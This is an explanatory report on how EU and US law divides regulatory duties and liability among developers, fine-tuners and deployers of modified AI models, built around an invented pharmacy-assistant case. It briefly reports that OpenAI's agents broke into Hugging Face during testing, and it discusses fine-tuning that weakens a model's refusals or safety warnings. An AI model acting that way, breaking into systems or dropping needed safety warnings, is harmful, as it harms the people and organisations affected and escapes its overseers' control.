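According to the summary of the guidelines in Orrick's *EU Commission* (2025), the compute threshold never applies to the original provider. The European Commission says a model's life begins with its large pre-training run, the first and broadest stage of training, and includes everything the provider later does to the model, before or after release. The Commission chose this broad definition because developers repeatedly compress, merge and retrain their models, which makes it hard to say where one model ends and the next begins.

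A provider's duties therefore carry over from one update to the next instead of starting again. The provider must keep its documentation current and, if the model has systemic risk, keep assessing and reducing that risk. On the Commission's reading, for example, Moonshot's K3.1 Pro would be the same model as Kimi K3, despite its new name and much greater hacking ability. If K3 has systemic risk, Moonshot would have to include that increase in ability in its continuing assessment.

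The same small change can therefore have different legal effects depending on who makes it. If the original provider of a systemic-risk model weakens its refusals with an update, the provider's duty to manage systemic risk covers the result. If a downstream firm weakens the refusals to the same degree with the same data, it will usually have no duties as a model provider.

Hosted fine-tuning, in which the developer keeps control over the weights, falls in between. A footnote in the guidelines says that such control may be an important factor in deciding who modified the model, so the developer could count as the modifier. The customer's private version would then be part of the original model's lifecycle. The Commission would decide this case by case.

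### Substantial modification of high-risk systems

The rules on high-risk systems could still require somebody to test the pharmacy assistant. If it counts as a medical device that needs an outside safety assessment, it is high-risk under the AI Act. The software firm developed the assistant and sells it under its own name, so the firm is its provider, however little compute it used. Once the high-risk rules apply, the firm must manage the system's risks, control the quality of its data, keep technical documentation, allow for human oversight, and make the system accurate and robust. Before selling it, the firm must also complete a conformity assessment, which checks that the system meets these requirements.

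A later change can require a new assessment if it is a substantial modification, meaning that the first conformity assessment didn't foresee or plan for it, and that it either affects whether the system meets the high-risk requirements or alters its intended purpose. *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* (Schnurr, 2026) examines how this rule would work in practice. The paper is part of a project at the Centre on Regulation in Europe (CERRE), a think tank. Members including Apple, Booking.com and Microsoft gave the project support or input. All three have an interest in keeping the rules on updates light, although CERRE says the views are the author's own.

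Unlike the threshold for models, which depends on how much training a change took, this test depends on what the change does. Schnurr lists fine-tuning, new system prompts, different filters and changes in human oversight among the modifications that could matter. When a change requires a new assessment, the Blue Guide, which the AI Act draws on, doesn't require a company to repeat tests on parts of the product that the change didn't affect.

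The Act leaves some doubt about which changes require a new assessment. Its definition covers a change that affects compliance, while the explanatory text in the European Commission's *Recital 128* refers to one that "may affect" it. The second wording would cover far more updates, because almost any fine-tuning may affect a model's accuracy or robustness. Under the first, the firm needs to compare the versions to find out whether it needs a new assessment. Under either wording, it would be unwise to release a fine-tuned version without testing it.

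The legal text in myctrl.tools' *Article 43.4* requires a new assessment of a modified system even if the current deployer keeps using it and doesn't distribute it.

### How Article 25 moves the duties

Under Article 25 of the Act, anyone other than the provider who substantially modifies a high-risk system becomes the provider of the modified system. The same applies to a company that gives a high-risk purpose to a system that didn't have one. Schnurr gives the example of a company that uses a general chatbot to build a tool for ranking job applicants. The company becomes the provider of a high-risk system because of what it uses the chatbot for, even if it doesn't alter the underlying model.

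In the pharmacy case, the chain's new system prompt sharply raised the fine-tuned model's failure rate. If the firm hadn't planned in its assessment for customers to rewrite the prompt, the chain may have made a substantial modification. It would then become the provider of the changed system and have to get it assessed. If the firm had instead offered several approved prompts and tested each one, the chain could have switched between them without taking on the firm's duties.

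The chain couldn't complete an assessment without the firm's records, so Article 25 requires the original provider to cooperate closely with the new one. It must hand over necessary information and provide the technical access and help the new provider can reasonably expect. Schnurr says it is still unclear which documents this covers, how much access is reasonable and what the original provider may withhold as a trade secret. A chain that needs the firm's test questions and training records should therefore ask for them in its contract.

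The original provider can avoid this duty by clearly specifying that nobody may turn its system into a high-risk one. But a separate paragraph of the law, which has no such exception, requires suppliers of components for high-risk systems to agree in writing what information and help they will provide. According to Schnurr, it is therefore unclear whether a supplier that forbids high-risk uses could still have to help a customer that builds its system into a high-risk product. The law also doesn't make clear where the supplier must state the ban, or whether it must also enforce the ban with technical measures.

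Some original providers may never learn that their system has been modified. The Act requires providers to register high-risk systems in an EU database, but it doesn't seem to require a modifier to notify the company whose system it changed. A supplier with thousands of customers can hardly monitor each one. Cooperation is therefore less useful as an early warning, because it begins only when the new provider knows its duties and asks for help.

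### Learning that the provider planned in advance

Weekly updates would be unmanageable if each one needed a new conformity assessment. Article 43 of the EU AI Act makes an exception for systems that continue to learn after release. Changes to these systems don't count as a substantial modification if the provider determined them in advance, assessed them in the first conformity assessment and described them in the technical documentation. This exception is the European counterpart of the FDA's predetermined change plans.

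The European Commission text describes such learning as automatic adaptation. The software firm's updates might not fit that description if an engineer reviews and approves each version. This probably makes little difference, because the definition of substantial modification excludes changes planned for in the first assessment. Adding human review shouldn't make the firm lose the benefit of its plan.

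Under this law, a plan exempts an update from a new assessment only if the update stays within the plan's terms. If the firm's plan covers training on reviewed corrections about doses and limits harmful compliance to 1 percentage point above the original version's rate, an update that meets those terms needs no new assessment. One that raises the rate by 6 points would fall outside them. The firm can tell whether an update meets the terms only by testing it, so relying on the plan means testing every version.

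Schnurr points out that providers have a strategic choice about how broad to make the first assessment. A broader assessment costs more at the start, but fewer later changes by the provider and its customers will then trigger a reassessment, which customers sometimes have to pay for.

### Cases that the Act leaves unsettled

Many ordinary changes are hard to classify. Schnurr imagines a retailer with a high-risk system that ranks applicants for entry-level jobs. If the retailer starts using it to judge existing staff for promotion, feeds it attendance records and adds analysis of video interviews, the change is probably substantial. Smaller versions of this change are less clear:

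- The retailer uses the same system for every job it advertises, so the purpose is similar but more people are affected.
- It retrains the system on the past year's applications, and accuracy shifts slightly between demographic groups.
- It alters the scoring and lowers the cut-off through the seller's own settings page, without new code or training.
- The seller replaces the underlying general-purpose model with a newer one, and the system's accuracy changes significantly.

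The last case would be hard for the retailer to manage. The company that supplies its supplier may treat the new version as the same model, while the system built on it may need reassessment. The rules for models and the rules for systems use different tests and reference points, so a routine update under one could be a substantial modification under the other.

A change can also affect products that nobody has touched. In another of Schnurr's examples, a hospital uses one AI system to estimate patients' risk before surgery. Its scores feed a second system that advises on anaesthetic and a third that monitors patients for deterioration after surgery. The maker of the first system retrains it under a declared plan, and it becomes more accurate for elderly patients. But the third system's alarms were set using the old scores, so it may now miss patients who are deteriorating. No single system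 has undergone a substantial modification, yet the combination has become more dangerous. Only the hospital sees the systems working together, so it would be wise to test them together after each update, regardless of who is legally required to do so.

General-purpose assistants pose a different problem because they start without an assessed purpose. An employer might give all its staff a chatbot, and the personnel department might use it first to summarise applications and later to compare candidates. At some point the employer may have given the chatbot a high-risk purpose without anyone deciding to. Schnurr warns that a low threshold for finding such a change of purpose could turn many ordinary users into providers of high-risk systems. A high threshold would let employers use an unregulated assistant for much of what a regulated recruitment tool does.

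AI agents, which carry out tasks with little supervision, may drift into high-risk work without any employee choosing it. According to the law firm Arthur Cox, the Commission's draft guidelines on classifying high-risk systems apply to agents and other connected systems whose linked actions serve a high-risk purpose. Such a system could therefore be classified as high-risk while it remains unclear whether the agent's supplier or the company running it holds the duties.

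Models that drift through repeated small updates also pose a problem for the law. Schnurr suggests that regulators could periodically check whether a series of updates adds up to a substantial modification, though this would create more work for companies. The Act already helps by using the first conformity assessment as its reference point, so a firm has to compare its latest version with what it originally planned.

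It is also unclear when testing a new version becomes releasing it. The Act exempts research and testing before a product reaches the market, but not testing in real-world conditions, so the exemption may not cover A/B tests like those at OpenAI and Cursor. The Act has a procedure for real-world tests of high-risk systems, with registration, oversight and informed consent, but no equivalent for general-purpose models. An A/B test can prevent a bad release, but it exposes some users to the new version before the developer knows whether it is safe.

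### When the European rules apply

The rules on general-purpose models have applied since August 2025, and the Commission has been able to enforce them since August 2026. It can demand information, order a provider to reduce risks or withdraw a model, and fine providers up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Providers of models released before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply.

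The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed the AI Act's high-risk rules because technical standards and national authorities weren't ready. The law firm Cooley gives the new dates as 2 December 2027 for stand-alone uses such as recruitment, and 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices. If the pharmacy assistant is a medical device, the Act's rules on substantial modification won't apply to it until the second date. Medical device law has its own requirements in the meantime.

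Cooley explains that a type of system lawfully on the market by the relevant date can stay there without the new duties as long as its design doesn't change significantly. This could reward a company for leaving an old system alone when it needs a safety improvement. A product that retrains every week might soon lose the exemption, depending on whether planned learning counts as a significant design change.

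The delay was meant to give companies time to prepare, but much of the guidance they need was slow to arrive. *Supporting the implementation of the AI Act with clear guidelines* lists the Commission's plans, which include separate guidelines on substantial modification and on responsibilities along the supply chain. In June 2026, Schnurr described both as still being developed. The Commission released draft classification guidelines on 19 May 2026, according to Duball in *European Commission delivers draft high-risk AI guidelines after delays*. Standards are further behind. By October 2026, the updated timeline in European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025) listed one published standard for high-risk systems, on quality management, and the rest were unfinished.

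### Frontier-safety laws in California and New York

State laws in the United States impose duties on developers of the most powerful models, but cover few of the companies that modify those models. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53), which took effect in January 2026, applies to "frontier models", which are trained with more than $10^{26}$ operations. That total includes the original training run and any later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning or other material modification by the developer. A developer can therefore bring its own model under the law by continuing to train it.

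The law's duties fall on "frontier developers", defined as those that have used that much compute themselves or intend to. On the plainest reading, a company that downloads a frontier model and fine-tunes it lightly isn't a frontier developer. In the pharmacy case, the threshold is more than two million times the compute used for fine-tuning and about 16 times the compute used to train the base model.

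This definition may leave a gap when two large companies each do part of the training. If one trains a base model with $6\times10^{25}$ operations and a second uses another $6\times10^{25}$ to modify it, the final model has taken $1.2\times10^{26}$, but neither company has used more than $10^{26}$. The second could argue that it isn't a frontier developer, although a court might decide that the original run counts towards its total. The answer would be clearer under the Commission's criterion, because the second company used as much compute as the first, which is three times the European threshold.

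SB 53 requires frontier developers to publish a transparency report when they release a new frontier model or a substantially modified version of an old one. Developers with annual revenue above $500 million must also publish a safety framework that explains how they decide when a modification is substantial enough to need a new report. Each of these companies therefore writes its own test, but outsiders can read the test and criticise it if it is weak. California's attorney general can also seek penalties of up to $1 million per violation if a company breaks its framework.

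The law mainly addresses catastrophes, such as a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or causes over $1 billion in damage. Dangerous advice to one pharmacy customer would fall well outside that category, whichever company had modified the model.

New York's RAISE Act, which the governor signed in December 2025, takes effect in January 2027. Amendments brought its definitions, including the $10^{26}$ threshold, close to California's, so small downstream modifiers should fall outside it too. The version legislators first passed would also have covered some models distilled from a frontier model, if training them cost more than $5 million.

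An earlier California bill, SB 1047, dealt with derived models directly. A company that fine-tuned a covered model with at least $3\times10^{25}$ operations, at a cost of more than $10 million, would have become the developer of a new covered model. This compute threshold was 30% of the $10^{26}$ operations that then defined a covered model, close to the third that the Commission later chose. But below that level, the result would have been a "covered model derivative", and the bill expressly required the original developer to take reasonable care that neither its model nor the derivatives created an unreasonable risk of critical harm. This would have been difficult for a company that had released its weights.

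Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047 in September 2024, objecting partly that it focused on the largest and most expensive models when smaller, specialised ones might be just as dangerous. Its successor, SB 53, kept a size threshold but dropped the rule on derivative models.

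## Deciding who pays when a changed model does harm

Regulators can fine a company that neglects its duties, but the fine doesn't go to the injured person. That person normally has to claim compensation from one of the companies involved, and if the company refuses to pay, a court has to decide.

Most claims are for negligence or product liability. In a negligence claim, the injured person has to show that the company was careless, for example because it skipped a test that a sensible company would have run. In a product liability claim, the court looks mainly at whether the product was defective, which roughly means less safe than people had a right to expect. If it was, the maker may have to pay even if it was careful.

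In both kinds of claim, the carelessness or the defect must have caused the harm, and comparing versions of the model can help show whether it did. If someone changed the model after release, the court may also need to know whether the original developer could have foreseen the change, and who controlled the model when it went wrong. A developer that published its weights may never have heard of the company that changed them, so it has a better argument for not paying than one that hosts the model.

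### What the EU's new directive covers

The European Union's *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024), usually called the Product Liability Directive, replaces a 1985 law and applies to products that first reach the market after 8 December 2026. Its definition of a product includes software, which ends an argument among lawyers that Januschewsky recalls in *Neue Produkthaftung* (2026). The explanatory recitals that open the *Directive of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2024) mention AI systems specifically, and add that it makes no difference whether customers install the software or use it over the internet.

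A product is defective if it lacks the safety that people are entitled to expect or that the law requires. Courts must consider how the maker presented the product and how people could reasonably be expected to use it, including some kinds of misuse. Warnings alone can't make a defective product safe, so a notice alone on the pharmacy assistant's screen saying that it may give wrong doses would not protect the software firm.

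Only individuals can claim compensation under the directive. It covers death, physical injury, medically recognised psychological harm, damage to property unless the owner uses it only for work, and the loss of data not used for work. An injured customer can recover lost wages, and national law decides whether they can also claim for pain and suffering. Purely financial loss, a breach of privacy or discrimination is not enough by itself for a claim. ActuIA's *Agents IA* (2026) reports that JPMorgan Chase warned in October 2026 that customers who gave an AI agent their login details would bear any losses. Someone whose agent emptied their account couldn't recover the money under the directive.

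### Manufacturers, component makers and modifiers

Anyone who develops a product, or puts their own name on someone else's, is its manufacturer. In the pharmacy case, the software firm is therefore the manufacturer of the assistant. The base model counts as a component, since components can be intangible. If a defect in the base model makes the assistant defective, the injured customer can claim the full amount from either the firm or the base model's developer.

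A component maker has a defence if the fault lies in the design of the finished product or in the instructions the manufacturer gave the component maker. The developer could argue that its general-purpose model was good enough for general purposes, and that the firm caused the problem by using it to advise on medicines.

A company also becomes a manufacturer if it substantially modifies a product outside the original manufacturer's control and then supplies it or starts using it. The directive takes its test for a substantial modification from product safety law, such as the AI Act. Where safety law has no test, a modification is substantial if it changes the product's performance, purpose or type in a way the original risk assessment didn't foresee, and also creates a new hazard or increases the risk. This definition doesn't depend on the amount of computation, so a short fine-tuning run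 could qualify.

The modifier can escape liability by proving that the defect relates to a part of the product that its modification didn't affect. This rule makes sense for a refurbished washing machine, where a new motor doesn't affect the door. It is hard to apply to a language model, because even a small LoRA add-on can affect any of the model's answers.

### Control after release

Manufacturers can normally avoid liability by proving that the defect probably didn't exist when they put the product on the market. This defence would be generous to makers of AI products that change every week, so the directive restricts it. A manufacturer can't use it if the defect comes from software (including updates), a connected service or a substantial modification still within its control, or from the lack of an update needed for safety.

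"Control" has a broad meaning here. A manufacturer keeps control of a product for as long as it can supply updates, and it also controls changes by other people if it authorised or consented to them. The recitals also address learning systems, stating that a manufacturer that designs a product able to develop unexpected behaviour "should remain liable for behaviour that causes harm".

These rules fit a hosted model well but are harder to apply to a developer that has published its weights. Under the recitals, a manufacturer shouldn't be liable when an owner fails to install a safety update. This helps such a developer, but its licence could be a problem. Most open-weight licences expressly allow modification, and if that counts as authorising every modification, the developer may remain responsible for defects that strangers introduce. Under the recitals, a manufacturer doesn't consent to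 the addition of a component just by making it technically possible or by not forbidding it, but these licences go further by granting permission. Courts may well decide that general permission to the whole world isn't the kind of consent the directive means, but they haven't yet had a chance to.

Manufacturers also have a development-risk defence, which protects them if nobody could have discovered the defect with the scientific knowledge available while they controlled the product. Courts judge this by the most advanced knowledge accessible, so a firm can't rely on its own ignorance. The software firm would struggle to use this defence for weakened refusals, because that risk has been public knowledge since 2023. The defence might be easier to use for a failure that appeared only after an unusual series of updates.

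### When open-source models are exempt

The directive excludes free and open-source software that people develop or supply outside a commercial activity, so a student who posts a fine-tuned model as a hobby should not be liable under it. A company that gives away its model's weights is harder to classify, because the directive also covers products that businesses supply free of charge.

The recitals say that putting open-source software in a public repository doesn't count as supplying it to the market, unless this happens in the course of a commercial activity. They don't explain how to treat a company that gives away a model and charges for hosted access to it. Januschewsky, an Austrian software maker, suspects that the business connection matters more than the fact that the model is free. It is also unclear whether many open-weight models are open-source in this sense, because the recitals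 describe software whose source code is openly shared and which anyone may run, change and pass on, whereas some open-weight licences forbid particular uses.

If the exclusion for free, non-commercial software applies to the base model, the injured customer can't hold its developers liable. A company that builds the model into a commercial product is still liable for the model's defects. A small firm could therefore be the only one liable for a flaw in a model it could never have afforded to train.

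### How an injured person can prove a claim

The customer still has to prove that the product was defective, that they suffered damage and that the defect caused it. That would be very hard without the firm's training records and test results, so the directive gives claimants some help.

A claimant who presents enough evidence to make the claim plausible can ask the court to order the company to disclose relevant evidence it holds. The court must limit the order to what is necessary and proportionate, and can protect trade secrets. It can also require the company to present the evidence in an understandable form. For a model with 31 weekly versions, that could mean a readable account of what each update changed instead of log files.

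Courts must also presume some things unless the company disproves them:

- The product was defective, if the company fails to disclose the evidence, if the product broke a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent that kind of harm, or if it obviously malfunctioned in normal use.
- The defect caused the harm, if the product was defective and the harm is of a kind that such a defect typically causes.
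- The product was defective, or the defect caused the harm, if technical complexity makes this excessively difficult to prove and the claimant shows that it is likely.

The last presumption may matter most for AI. According to the recitals, a claimant doesn't have to explain how an AI system works to show that proving the case would be excessively difficult. The customer would still need some evidence that a defect was likely, such as a saved copy of the dangerous answer and a pharmacist's opinion that it was wrong.

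### Time limits and old products

An injured person has three years to sue from when they learned, or should have learned, about the damage, the defect and who is responsible. The right to compensation normally ends ten years after the product reached the market, or after 25 years for injuries that are slow to appear. A substantial modification restarts the ten years, but smaller updates don't.

This could produce odd results for a product that changes in small steps. Suppose the pharmacy assistant goes on sale in January 2027 and is never substantially modified. A customer hurt by a bad update in March 2037 would have no claim under the directive, even if the update was only a week old.

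The old law continues to apply to products that were on the market before 9 December 2026. But under the recitals, a substantially modified product counts as a new one, and the modification can come from an update or from an AI system's continuous learning. One substantial change could therefore bring an assistant released in 2025 under the new rules.

### Which countries have adopted the new rules

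The directive requires every EU country to pass its own law by 9 December 2026. In August, Reed Smith's *EU Product Liability Directive* (2026) listed three that had done so: Hungary, Croatia and Lithuania. Another twelve had draft laws, and the firm found no progress in Greece, Luxembourg, Malta, Portugal or Spain.

Germany's parliament passed its act on 8 October, and the government published it on 27 October. That brings the number of countries known to have finished to four, though others may have done so since August. Austria still had only a ministry draft on 4 December, according to Januschewsky.

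A directive doesn't by itself give one private party a claim against another. In a country that misses the deadline, the injured customer would have to rely on existing national law, which judges must interpret in line with the directive as far as they can.

The national laws also differ in ways that could affect the pharmacy case. Covington (2025), another law firm, updated its survey in August 2026 and found that nine countries, including Germany and the Netherlands, planned to keep the development-risk defence. Finland's draft had no such defence, so a manufacturer there could be liable for a defect that nobody could have discovered. Reed Smith adds that Finland and Sweden have drafted less demanding wording for the presumption about technical difficulty, and that courts may have to decide whether the directive allows this.

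### An injury at the pharmacy

In the invented case, a pharmacy customer asks whether two medicines are safe to take together, and the assistant tells the pharmacist that they are. The combination is rare but dangerous, and the customer suffers internal bleeding that costs €80,000 in care and lost earnings. The assistant was on sale under the new rules. A safe assistant would have given a warning, and who has to pay depends on why this one did not.

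#### A flaw in the base model

Suppose the developer's filter for dangerous material also removed most of the text about this interaction, so the base model never learned about it. The software firm is liable, because it made the assistant and is responsible for the components it built in.

The developer may also be liable. It could argue that its free release falls under the open-source exclusion, that a general model doesn't have to know rare drug interactions, or that the firm was wrong to design a medical product around the model. The customer would answer that medical use was easy to foresee. A court might be less sympathetic to the developer if it knew about the gap and didn't mention it.

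If both are liable, the customer can collect the whole €80,000 from either. If the firm pays and a national court then decides that the developer should bear 70%, the firm can claim €56,000 back from the developer, unless the two agreed otherwise in their licence. If one company goes bankrupt, the other has to bear the loss.

#### The fine-tuning

Suppose the base model gave the right warning, but the firm trained it on an outdated table that listed the combination as safe. The firm is liable. The developer can probably show that the defect wasn't in the model it released and that it had no control over the firm's training. The developer's main risk is that a court treats the licence as authorising the change.

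#### Weekly updates run by the software firm

In this version, pharmacists often typed corrections asking the assistant to stop giving unnecessary warnings. After several weeks of training on those corrections, it stopped giving this warning too. The firm is liable again because it supplied the update. The fact that the pharmacists wrote the corrections doesn't reduce what the firm owes the customer, because the directive doesn't allow a reduction when a third party contributed to the harm.

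The firm is therefore liable whichever of these three changes caused the harm, and the customer can win without finding out which one did. The cause matters much more to the companies, because it affects who can recover money from whom.

#### Weekly updates run by the pharmacy chain

Suppose the firm then gives its training tools to the chain, which starts running the updates itself. Before this, the chain had only used the assistant, which wouldn't make it a manufacturer. Whether it now counts as one depends on what the firm agreed to and how much the update changed the assistant.

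| Situation | Who is probably liable under the directive |
|---|---|
| The firm authorised these updates | The firm, because it still controls the product |
| The firm didn't authorise them, and the update was a substantial modification | The chain, as manufacturer of the modified assistant |
| The firm didn't authorise them, and the update wasn't a substantial modification | Perhaps nobody |

Even in the second row, the chain may not count as a manufacturer. It only becomes one if it modified the product outside the firm's control, and the firm may still control the product if it can send its own updates. The third row could leave the customer without a claim, because the recitals exclude companies that make smaller changes, and the firm can argue that the defect appeared later and that it didn't cause it.

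The customer could still sue the chain for negligence, because the directive leaves other claims under national law in place. Many injured customers would start with the pharmacy because they know its name and its pharmacist gave them the advice.

### Claims in the United States

The United States has no general equivalent of the EU directive. State law governs most personal injury claims, and judges have developed much of it case by case, so the rules vary from state to state.

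In a negligence claim, the customer would have to show that a company owed them a duty of care, failed to take reasonable care and caused the injury as a result. The published research on fine-tuning would help show that a reasonable firm would have compared the versions before release. A claim against the developer would depend more on what the developer could foresee and whether it adequately warned those who modify the model.

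Product liability law in most states recognises defects in manufacturing, design and warnings. It also has rules for component makers, which the American Law Institute set out in its influential *Restatement (Third) of Torts*. A supplier is liable if its component was defective and caused the harm. It can also be liable for a sound component if it substantially participated in integrating the component into the product and that integration made the product defective. A developer that only publishes weights has little to do with the finished product, so it takes on less risk than one whose engineers help a customer fine-tune the model and design its filters.

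#### Machines with their guards removed

Courts dealt with modified products long before AI. In *Robinson v. Reed-Prentice* (1980), an employer had cut a hole in the safety gate of a moulding machine, and a worker injured his hand. New York's highest court held that the manufacturer wasn't liable for a safe machine that somebody else had made dangerous. In *Liriano v. Hobart* (1998), a shop had removed the guard from a meat grinder. The same court decided that a manufacturer might still have to warn people about the dangers of a modification it could foresee, even if it wasn't liable for the design. Many other states also allow claims over the design when the modification was foreseeable.

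Training away a model's refusals is roughly like removing the guard from a grinder. The comparison fails when the fine-tuning is meant to be harmless, because a shop can see that its grinder has no guard, while the software firm may not know that it has removed anything. That strengthens the argument for a warning from the developer.

#### Cases against upstream suppliers

*Garcia v. Character Technologies* is the clearest AI case so far to reach an upstream supplier. After her 14-year-old son, who had become attached to a chatbot on the Character.AI app, died by suicide, a mother sued both the app's maker and Google, where the maker's founders had earlier worked on the technology. In May 2025 a federal judge in Florida refused to dismiss most of the claims. The judge treated the app as a product for claims about its design, and allowed the claim against Google as a component maker to continue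 because the mother had alleged that Google substantially participated in integrating its models into the app.

That decision meant only that the allegations, if true, could support a claim. The companies agreed to settle in January 2026, so no court decided whether Google was liable. It would also be a stretch to apply the ruling to a developer that had no contact with the company using its weights.

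In *Raine v. OpenAI*, filed in August 2025, the parents of a 16-year-old claim that ChatGPT contributed to his suicide. OpenAI, which denies liability, developed the model and ran the product, so it can't blame another company's model or modifications. *Mobley v. Workday* involves a supplier, but the claims fall under discrimination law. In 2024 a federal judge in California allowed a job applicant to sue Workday as an agent of the employers that used its screening software.

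#### New and proposed laws

California's AB 316, in force since January 2026, bars defendants who developed, modified or used an AI system from arguing that they aren't responsible because it acted autonomously. They can still dispute causation and foreseeability, and argue that somebody else was at fault. In the pharmacy case, the firm could blame the developer or the chain, but not the assistant itself. The law has no rule for dividing responsibility among the companies.

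The AI LEAD Act, a federal bill that Senators Dick Durbin and Josh Hawley introduced in September 2025, would go further. It would treat AI systems as products and create a federal right to sue their developers for defective design and inadequate warnings. A deployer that caused harm by substantially modifying a system would be liable as if it were the developer. The bill would also restrict contracts in which developers unreasonably limit their liability. It will lapse when the current Congress ends in early January 2027 unless it passes first.

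#### The argument for negligence

The legal scholar Ramakrishnan, in *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence*, favors negligence for foundation models, the large general models on which companies build other products. Many other legal scholars think strict liability or product liability would suit AI better. Foundation models have so many uses, and developers release them in so many ways, that a flexible rule about reasonable care may work better than rules written for consumer goods. Product liability may not even cover some harms, such as those from an open-source release or from use inside the developer's own company. Negligence also lets a court weigh a model's benefits to people other than its developer. Under strict liability, a developer could have to pay for all the harm while receiving only part of the benefit, which might discourage useful releases.

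An injured person may be unable to prove that an AI company was careless. To address this, Ramakrishnan proposes borrowing a rule from product liability. If a model's behaviour closely resembles a crime or deliberate wrong, or clearly falls short of the safety people could legitimately expect, the injured person could take the case to a jury without further evidence of carelessness. The rule might cover an assistant that says a dangerous combination of medicines is safe. It would serve some of the same purposes as the EU's presumption for obvious malfunctions.

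Ramakrishnan also warns that liability can discourage developers from investigating risks and disclosing what they find, because their own research may become evidence against them. If the software firm tests every version and keeps the results, for example, the customer's lawyers can demand them. The EU presumption against companies that withhold evidence only partly helps, because a company that never ran a test has no results to disclose. For this reason, Ramakrishnan thinks that courts can't govern frontier AI alone, and that regulators or neutral experts need power to check developers' work before anyone gets hurt.

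### Contracts and insurance

Companies can agree among themselves who will bear a loss. A developer can use its licence to offer the model without any guarantee. In an indemnity, one company promises to cover another's losses. For example, the pharmacy chain might require the firm to reimburse any compensation the chain has to pay. Companies can also agree by contract who must provide safety updates and who must hand over records after an injury. Reed Smith advises companies to settle both points before a claim arrives.

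These agreements don't bind the injured customer, who never signed them. The EU directive also forbids companies to limit or exclude their liability to an injured person by contract, and forbids national governments to cap it by law. A developer's disclaimer may still matter when the firm that paid the customer tries to recover a share from the developer.

The directive allows a manufacturer that builds a small company's software into its product to agree not to seek reimbursement from that company if the software is defective. The small company remains liable to the injured person. Covington reports that Germany and Slovakia left the rule on these agreements out of their drafts, and that the German government considered it unnecessary because contract law already allows them.

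An indemnity is worth little if the company that gave it can't pay. Suppose the firm's outdated table injures 25 customers, who lose €80,000 each, or €2 million in total. If the firm has €1 million of insurance and €300,000 of other assets, €700,000 remains unpaid. The developer probably isn't liable for the firm's table. To recover the rest, the customers would have to show that the chain was negligent, or hope that their country has a compensation scheme, which the directive allows but doesn't require. If the chain does have to pay, it will recover little from the bankrupt firm.

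Insurance can close that gap only if the policy covers this kind of harm. Reed Smith recommends checking policies for product liability, cyber risks and professional errors against the directive's wider scope. The German trade press release *Neues Produkthaftungsrecht* (2026) warns that existing business policies may have gaps, though the warning is also a sales opportunity for the insurance brokers it addresses. In the United States, Verisk, which writes standard wording for insurers, introduced optional exclusions for generative AI in January 2026. A firm that bought ordinary business cover before it started fine-tuning models may not be covered for harm those models cause.

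### The dispute over a separate EU liability law

In 2022 the European Commission proposed a second law, the AI Liability Directive, for claims based on fault. It would have helped injured people obtain evidence about high-risk AI systems and, under certain conditions, let courts presume that a defendant's fault had caused the AI's output. It could have helped with claims that the Product Liability Directive doesn't cover, such as a negligence claim against the pharmacy chain. The Commission announced in February 2025 that it would withdraw the proposal and formally did so on 6 October 2025, according to *Responsabilité des systèmes d'intelligence artificielle défectueux* (Touati, Stoliarchuk et al., 2026).

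Members of the European Parliament argued over this again on 22 October 2026. Stanciuc reports in *Von der Leyen’s centrist allies clash over AI liability rules* (2026) that Socialist and Green members wanted a new liability law, while the centre-right opposed one. Alex Agius Saliba, a Socialist, called the withdrawal "a big mistake". Kim van Sparrentak, a Green, argued that AI companies should be responsible for harm, as the maker of an exploding phone charger would be, and wanted the law to cover testing and development too.

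Arba Kokalari, a centre-right member, replied that the EU already had a full rulebook in the AI Act, parts of which weren't yet in force. The Commission had withdrawn the proposal as part of a drive to simplify EU law and make European companies more competitive. According to *Is Europe Ready for Advanced AI?* (Jahangir, 2026), the Commission's technology chief, Henna Virkkunen, had also repeatedly said that the AI Act was enough to deal with the risks of autonomous agents. The disagreement doesn't follow party lines exactly, since Axel Voss, also a centre-right member, is among those who have spoken of gaps in the law.

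Each side is partly right. Van Sparrentak's phone charger is a weak example because the new Product Liability Directive will already make the seller of a defective AI product liable for injuries. Kokalari's answer is also weak, since the AI Act mainly lets regulators impose duties and penalties and doesn't set up a system to compensate victims.

The stronger case for another law is that the Product Liability Directive doesn't cover some kinds of harm. Stanciuc reports that OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in the summer of 2026. Hugging Face couldn't claim under the directive because it is a company, and a model its developer is still testing probably doesn't yet count as a product on the market.

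## Proposals for dividing duties between upstream and downstream

Current law leaves gaps both upstream and downstream. Nobody may have a duty to check whether the fine-tuned pharmacy assistant still refuses dangerous requests, and the only company liable for an injury may be too small to pay for it. Researchers, lawyers and industry groups have proposed several ways to fill these gaps. Nearly all the proposals would give every party some duties, but they differ on who should have the most and how much the law should require.

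Any such rule raises four questions: who can foresee the harm, who can prevent it most cheaply, whom an injured person can find and make pay, and what happens to useful modifications. In the pharmacy case, the software firm knows that pharmacists will ask about restricted medicines, but the developer can improve the base model once for everyone who builds on it and probably has more money. A rule that frightened small firms away from fine-tuning would prevent some injuries but also deprive pharmacists of a useful tool.

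### Regulating modifiers directly

Williams and colleagues compare three options in detail. Governments could regulate modifiers directly, require upstream developers to limit the risks of modification, or pass no new rules and rely on guidance and liability law. They wrote with the EU and the UK in mind, and they expect a combination to work best.

Regulating modifiers directly would let an authority act against the company that made a dangerous change, instead of relying on the upstream developer to do so. Well-meaning firms would also know what they need to do. The duties could be light, such as registering or updating the developer's documentation to cover the change, or heavier, such as testing the modified model, repairing its safeguards and reporting incidents. If the developer has written a safety case, a structured argument with evidence that a model is safe enough for a particular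 use, the modifier could show that its change stays within the limits of that argument instead of starting from nothing.

The main difficulty is the number of modifiers. Microsoft's Azure OpenAI service, which lets customers modify models, grew from just over 1,000 organisations in early 2023 to more than 18,000 by the end of that year. Small firms would find the paperwork hardest. Some would leave the market and others would ignore the rules, and regulators would need more staff to catch those that did. There may also be too few people who can write or review a good safety case, so the quality of safety cases could fall as more companies have to produce them.

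A workable rule would therefore apply to only some modifiers. Williams and colleagues want the selection criteria to track risk, be easy to measure, be hard to game, and not cover too many people. Each criterion they consider fails at least one of these requirements.

| Criterion for selecting modifiers | Strength | Weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Revenue or number of staff | Easy to measure; selects firms with resources | Poor guide to risk |
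| Compute used for the change | Easy to measure | Misses cheap removal of safeguards; a firm can stop just below the limit |
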